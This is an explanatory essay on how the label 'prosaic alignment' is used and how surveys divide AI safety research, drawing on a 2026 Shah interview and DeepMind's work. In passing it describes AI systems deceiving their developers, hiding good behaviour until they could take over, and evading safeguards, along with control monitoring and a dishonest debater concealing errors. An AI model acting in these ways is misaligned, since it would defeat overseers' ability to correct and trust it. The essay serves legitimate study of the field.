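The critic called all four basically useless for aligning AGI significantly smarter than humans, even as a way to get AI systems to do the alignment research. In a later edit, the critic made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, which the critic thought valuable mainly for interpretability. Another commenter found the dismissal of oversight hard to understand, since anyone who hands alignment research to AI systems will want some way to oversee them.

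Interpretability research on neural networks fits both senses of the label, because it studies the kind of system from which prosaic AGI would come and much of it is experimental. The critic excluded it on cultural grounds, so "prosaic alignment" in this exchange meant something closer to a school of researchers whose habits the critic disliked. This makes the claim that the category contains no progress hard to test, since excluding promising work because its researchers think differently would remove possible counterexamples.

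### Aligning AI but not AGI

A comment on TsviBT's *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* takes the method sense even further. TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that this source will change the mind deeply. Many strong drives will act on everything inside it, so no feature will last unless something preserves it. Anyone who wants to preserve the property "this machine doesn't kill all humans" therefore has to know what sort of thing can survive such changes. TsviBT calls this reflective stability.

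The commenter doubts that "most people in prosaic alignment" are thinking about the problem, and concludes that they are working on aligning AI but not AGI. Christiano meant nearly the reverse, since he defined prosaic AI alignment as aligning a kind of AGI. The commenter says prosaic researchers tend to assume, without saying so, that humans will stay in charge of how an AGI updates its goals and beliefs. The commenter thinks this could succeed, but wants people to state the assumption and check that aligning present systems helps with a mind that can revise itself.

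### Shah in 2026

The method sense also appears in a June 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, was speaking for himself. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested to him that "prosaic, ordinary alignment techniques", the kinds of things AI companies were already doing, would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. Wiblin used "prosaic" as a synonym for "ordinary".

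Shah accepted the optimistic conclusion but did not adopt the word in his answer. He had found no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he thought it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. He agreed, for example, that developers might accidentally train a system to deceive them. But he expected reinforcement learning to cover tasks of a week or a month at most, not a year. The system would then most naturally learn to grab reward within that period, which is very different from pursuing an ambitious long-term goal that requires taking over the world. He knew of no argument that ruled out the short-term habit generalising into a long-term one.

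His other reason was that researchers will see many of the problems coming, such as the difficulty of overseeing AI systems and the need for interpretability, and can work on them beforehand. He thought this argument was weakest for the moment when AI systems become able to take over, because alignment techniques have to keep working across that change, even against a system that behaves well until it has the power to succeed.

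Wiblin asked how much comfort Shah took from the apparent good behaviour of current models. "I think not particularly", Shah replied. His original worry was about superhuman systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor. Current systems were not like that, so the success of alignment methods on them was not much evidence about the later problems. Shah leads the kind of research that the method sense describes, but he did not treat good results on present systems as proof that the methods will last. He valued the work for the chance to make progress and correct mistakes.

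Wiblin later described prosaic techniques as those "where we cross the river by feeling the stones", and Shah went along with this description. One of Shah's examples was the use of alignment research as training data. Two or three years earlier, people had favoured including it so that models would be better at helping with such research. By 2026 opinion had moved towards filtering it out, because it might teach a model to play a malicious AI or show it how to evade its developers' safeguards.

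Shah said that his team usually plans for problems three months to five years ahead, and that if it finds itself unprepared, the options include slowing or pausing development. A reader of the interview thought he was too comfortable, arguing that Shah seemed to believe AI would have to change a great deal before it posed the dangers he worried about, and that present alignment work might therefore be largely irrelevant to the systems that matter. The case for experimenting with present models originally relied on AGI being prosaic in Christiano's sense, and this objection casts doubt on that assumption.

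## Whether "prosaic versus agent foundations" sorts the field well

Shah's 2019 review of alignment research doesn't use the contrast between prosaic alignment and agent foundations to organize the field, and later reviewers have mostly used the label "prosaic alignment" for something else or dropped it. This suggests that the contrast doesn't divide the field well, since reviewers would presumably use it if it did.

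### How the surveys divide the field

In December 2021, weeks after the argument over Yudkowsky's transcript, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*. He sorted research by people's reasons for doing it and found five main types of approach:

- start from a particular story of how AGI causes a catastrophe, and work on preventing it
- develop a plan for building safe AGI, such as iterated amplification or debate
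- do "robustly good" work that seems useful in many scenarios, such as interpretability
- clear up confusion about concepts like intelligence and values
- build the field by bringing in more researchers

"Prosaic AI Alignment" comes later, in a list of four underlying beliefs that Nanda thought caused most of the disagreement about what to work on. (The others are about how soon AGI will arrive, how suddenly capabilities will rise and how hard alignment is.) This one is about whether people have already found all the key insights that AGI requires. If they have, AGI will resemble a more powerful version of current systems, and Nanda thought researchers should concentrate on aligning the strongest systems they have and on "other empirical work". If they haven't, he favoured robustly good approaches, field-building and conceptual work. Nanda therefore kept Christiano's meaning of the label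 and treated the case for experiments as a consequence of it.

The advice doesn't quite fit his own list. Interpretability is his main example of robustly good work, so it should suit people who think important insights are missing. But it mostly consists of experiments on current networks, which he recommends to people who think nothing is missing.

A longer draft of the overview, Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, mixes the supposed camps even more. It associates "deconfusion research" above all with MIRI, but lists several of Christiano's essays among Nanda's favourite examples of it. One is about what it means for an AI to be aligned with somebody's intentions, and another distinguishes an AI that works out a person's large goals from one that helps with what the person is already doing. Nanda later marked the draft "extremely out of date", but the grouping makes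 sense because Christiano spent much of his time clarifying concepts, whatever kind of AGI he had in mind.

A series of annual reviews shows the label going out of use. The 2023 review still had a heading for "prosaic alignment". One of its compilers would have preferred "blind output alignment" but kept the older name because it was well established. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* changed the heading to "iterative alignment", on the principle that a name should be one "that the people covered would endorse", and kept "prosaic alignment" as a cross-reference. A footnote points out that Christiano's post was about "the alignment of prosaic AGI, not the prosaic alignment of AGI".

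The category they renamed is narrower than either the target sense or the method sense. It covers "nudging base models by optimising their output", for example by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Interpretability has its own section, and so does scalable oversight, which includes debate. In 2023, the kind of scheme Christiano was proposing when he coined "prosaic alignment" was therefore listed under a different heading. The compilers also attributed to iterative alignment several hopeful assumptions that are not in Christiano's definition, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models learn roughly human concepts.

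The 2025 edition, by the research consultancy Arb Research, has no category called "prosaic". The word remains only as an ordinary adjective, in a complaint that Chinese companies often neglect even "prosaic safeguards". The main division is between black-box work, which studies how models behave, and white-box work, which studies their internals. Agent foundations is one of several mathematical agendas listed under "Theory".

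Arb Research also classified agendas on two scales adapted from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. One scale is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, from an optimistic case to a worst case. The other is the kind of work: engineering, studying behaviour, studying the algorithms inside a model, or developing concepts through mathematics and philosophy. Neither scale covers how people will build AGI, so "prosaic" in Christiano's sense doesn't correspond to a position on either.

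These compilers were not very confident in their own headings. In 2024 they found that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and in 2025 they tried clustering papers automatically, with poor results. They also admitted that what unites an agenda may be similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". People who use "prosaic alignment" to refer to a group of researchers often rely on all three at once.

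*Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, divides the field by problem. It puts iterated amplification and debate under scalable oversight because both are meant for cases where people cannot easily judge a system's output directly.

A forum proposal instead separates "blueprint-driven" agendas from "component-driven" ones. Blueprint-driven researchers start with an overall plan for solving alignment and look for parts to fit it, while component-driven researchers develop parts that fit with those they already have. The proposal classifies MIRI's agent foundations as blueprint-driven. Iterated amplification also started from an overall plan, so it would probably count as blueprint-driven too.

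### Separating the target from the method

"Prosaic versus agent foundations" conflates what kind of AGI the research is meant for with how researchers do it. The table below separates the two. Many researchers never state a view about how people will build AGI, so the table classifies work by what would have to be true for the work to help.

One of its examples comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC's theorists work on "heuristic arguments", mathematical explanations of what a neural network does that would let developers predict which unfamiliar inputs will make the network misbehave.

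| | Helps if AGI comes from known techniques | Does not depend on that |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly experimental** | Interpretability experiments on neural networks | No clear example |
| **Mainly theoretical** | Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals; ARC's heuristic arguments | Agent foundations |

The two-way split works well for the top left and bottom right cells. Interpretability experiments belong in the top left even when the person running them has no opinion about AGI, because tools for reading neural networks will be of limited use if AGI is built from something else. One theoretical agenda that Arb Research lists is motivated by the worry that present tools for reading and steering models will not transfer if later AI runs on a different computing substrate.

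Hubinger's overview and MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda both belong in the bottom left cell. "Prosaic versus agent foundations" sorts them poorly because they are prosaic in the target sense but not in the method sense, and they are not agent foundations either.

ARC's work is the clearest case, because it uses mathematics to study trained neural networks, a thoroughly prosaic target. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Developers who try a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen even once, so they will nearly always estimate the rate as zero. ARC wants to estimate the rate from the network's structure instead. Arb Research describes the current goal as a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. The previous year's edition summarised the agenda as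 "mech interp plus formal verification" (reverse-engineering networks and proving things about software) and filed it under "Theory".

The same ambiguity arises in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He complained that Christiano's research had become mathematical proofs. He saw more promise in the plan he attributed to the leading laboratories, which was to push training on human feedback as far as it would go, then use more capable AI systems to help people supervise AI and do alignment research. His complaint about method may be fair, but Christiano had not abandoned prosaic AI alignment as he defined it. If the label means experimental work, then Christiano, who coined it, had stopped doing prosaic alignment.

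The top right cell is empty because it is for experiments that would help align AGI even if AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and no system built on those ideas exists to experiment on. MIRI's undisclosed experiments might belong there, but outsiders can't check.

Wentworth comes fairly close in *The Plan*, which argues that engineering will be central to clearing up fundamental confusion. It points out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and suggests picking a confusing concept, such as abstraction or optimisation, and trying to build something that reliably works with it. Wentworth's own version is a "thermometer of abstraction". The work aims at general understanding, so it isn't tied to one way of building AGI, but it only partly fits the experimental row because it combines building with a good deal of mathematics.

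Steven Byrnes studies how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, hoping to give an AI similar ones. Arb Research quotes a description of the learning algorithm involved as "yet-to-be-invented", which by definition puts this work outside prosaic AI alignment. Byrnes uses evidence from neuroscience, but mainly to develop a theory. It would be odd to call this agent foundations, so the work doesn't fit well in either category.

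### How much the misplacements matter

The best argument for the shorthand is that it distinguishes two real groups of people. Fine-tuning language models requires different training from proving theorems about idealised agents. The first group expects evidence from experiments and the second from proofs and careful argument, and they often have different employers and colleagues. A newcomer deciding what to study may find this distinction more useful than a table about the origins of AGI.

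Staffing estimates lend some support to this argument. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* roughly estimates more than 1,000 full-time equivalents in iterative alignment and more than 100 in mainstream interpretability. ARC's theory work had between one and ten, and the mathematical agenda led by Vanessa Kosoy had three. If a label misclassifies ARC's theory work, it misclassifies less than 1% of this workforce.

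The number of people working on each agenda is a poor test of how well the labels sort ideas, though. An agenda with three researchers can be as distinct as one with a thousand. Someone who wants to know what theory can contribute to aligning neural networks might reasonably skip "prosaic alignment" because they want theory, and skip "agent foundations" because they want results about neural networks. They would then miss ARC's work, which is the kind they were looking for.

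"Experimental" and "theoretical" would describe the difference in training and evidence without implying anything about AGI. They would not convey that researchers who share a method also tend to share a view of what counts as progress, which is a reason to keep the shorthand. But defining the category partly by such shared views is risky, as the 2024 dispute over interpretability showed.

Research agendas can also move between categories. Shard theory began as a theory of how training produces a collection of separate influences on an agent's behaviour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says it had become "more of an empirical ML agenda", but still lists its descendants under theory. If the categories are defined by method, an agenda that changed its method would have to change category, even if it kept the same people and central idea.

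The other common objection is that "prosaic" sounds dismissive, since in ordinary English it means unimaginative. Christiano almost certainly didn't mean it as an insult, because he applied it to the problem he had chosen to work on. But most of the people it now covers did not choose the label, which was a sensible reason to look for another name in the annual reviews. Arb Research calls iterative alignment "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", which suggests that there was no obvious person to consult about a name and that many of the engineers involved don't think of themselves as having an agenda.

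The new name, "iterative alignment", avoids the slight in "prosaic" but doesn't completely replace it. It fits the practice of adjusting a model, looking at the result and adjusting it again. But it doesn't indicate whether AGI will come from known techniques, and it would be a strange name for ARC's proofs. Someone who needs Christiano's category still has to write "aligning AGI built from known techniques", which is longer but much harder to misread.

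### When most alignment work is on language models

The label "prosaic" can be a poor guide to the choices made inside a leading laboratory, such as Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their safety team used to favour conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It avoided problems that were immediate priorities for Gemini, Google's family of language models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. This changed with a newer area of work called Deep Alignment, whose researchers look for projects likely to generalise to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put the results into production.

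They give three reasons for the change. Progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Choices made now may also affect the alignment of later systems, as they have with models that reason in readable language. And if AGI comes soon, near-future versions of Gemini may drive the research that produces their successors, so those versions would need to be aligned.

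The old and new approaches both aim at AI built from known techniques, so the target sense of "prosaic" does not distinguish them. The method sense separates them slightly, because the team now does more work on production models, although the team was already running experiments. The biggest change was in the team's view of which systems it could learn from. The summary does not use the word "prosaic", and the word would not have helped Shah and Farquhar explain the change.

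Their first reason need not conflict with the doubts Shah had expressed a month earlier about learning from current models. Those doubts concerned superhuman systems, while the summary's claim is about systems that can speed up AI research. Such systems may arrive sooner and look more like today's.

DeepMind's interpretability team also changed direction. It had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can hope to interpret. After mostly negative results when it tried to use them for practical tasks, the team moved to what it calls a pragmatic approach, which starts from a problem and tests whether looking inside the model helps to solve it. Whether this change was right is an important question, but researchers on both sides of it belong in the same cell of the table.

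Much of the team's other work, such as AI control, isn't alignment in the strict sense. Control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and try to stop it doing damage, for example by monitoring what it does. They experiment on language models, so people who use "prosaic alignment" loosely may include control, even though it is meant for cases where alignment has failed.

The same team still does theory. For example, it studied a weakness of debate in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy problem into many hard ones and hides a mistake among them. The honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't tell which part to attack. In the team's revised scheme, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then identify an unreasonable probability, but can't, because it can't untangle its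 own argument either.

Another group in the team proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and that observers can identify this model from the agents' behaviour without assuming the agents are highly rational. The result is about agents in general and would fit beside agent foundations in the table. The group is also developing measures of how strongly language models pursue goals. Classifying researchers by a list of employers, like the one Shimi gave in 2021, would put all these people in the prosaic camp.

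Agent foundations researchers also differ among themselves. Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who has worked on agent foundations at MIRI, as saying that research partners in AI safety tend to drift apart over the years as their tastes diverge. Demski adds that one spring, conversations with Scott Garrabrant and other regular colleagues became more concrete, as though they had "arrived at a shared space". This convergence was among theorists rather than between theorists and experimenters, which suggests that "agent foundations" had been covering quite separate lines of thought.

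The target sense still separates the laboratories from people who expect AGI to need something more. In a note to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Kosoy doubts that plain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products, will transform the world. If they do, Kosoy expects the reason to be that they are implicitly doing reinforcement learning. Byrnes is preparing for an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. A laboratory that trains language models and plans for its next few generations has bet against Byrnes, whether its alignment researchers run experiments or prove theorems.
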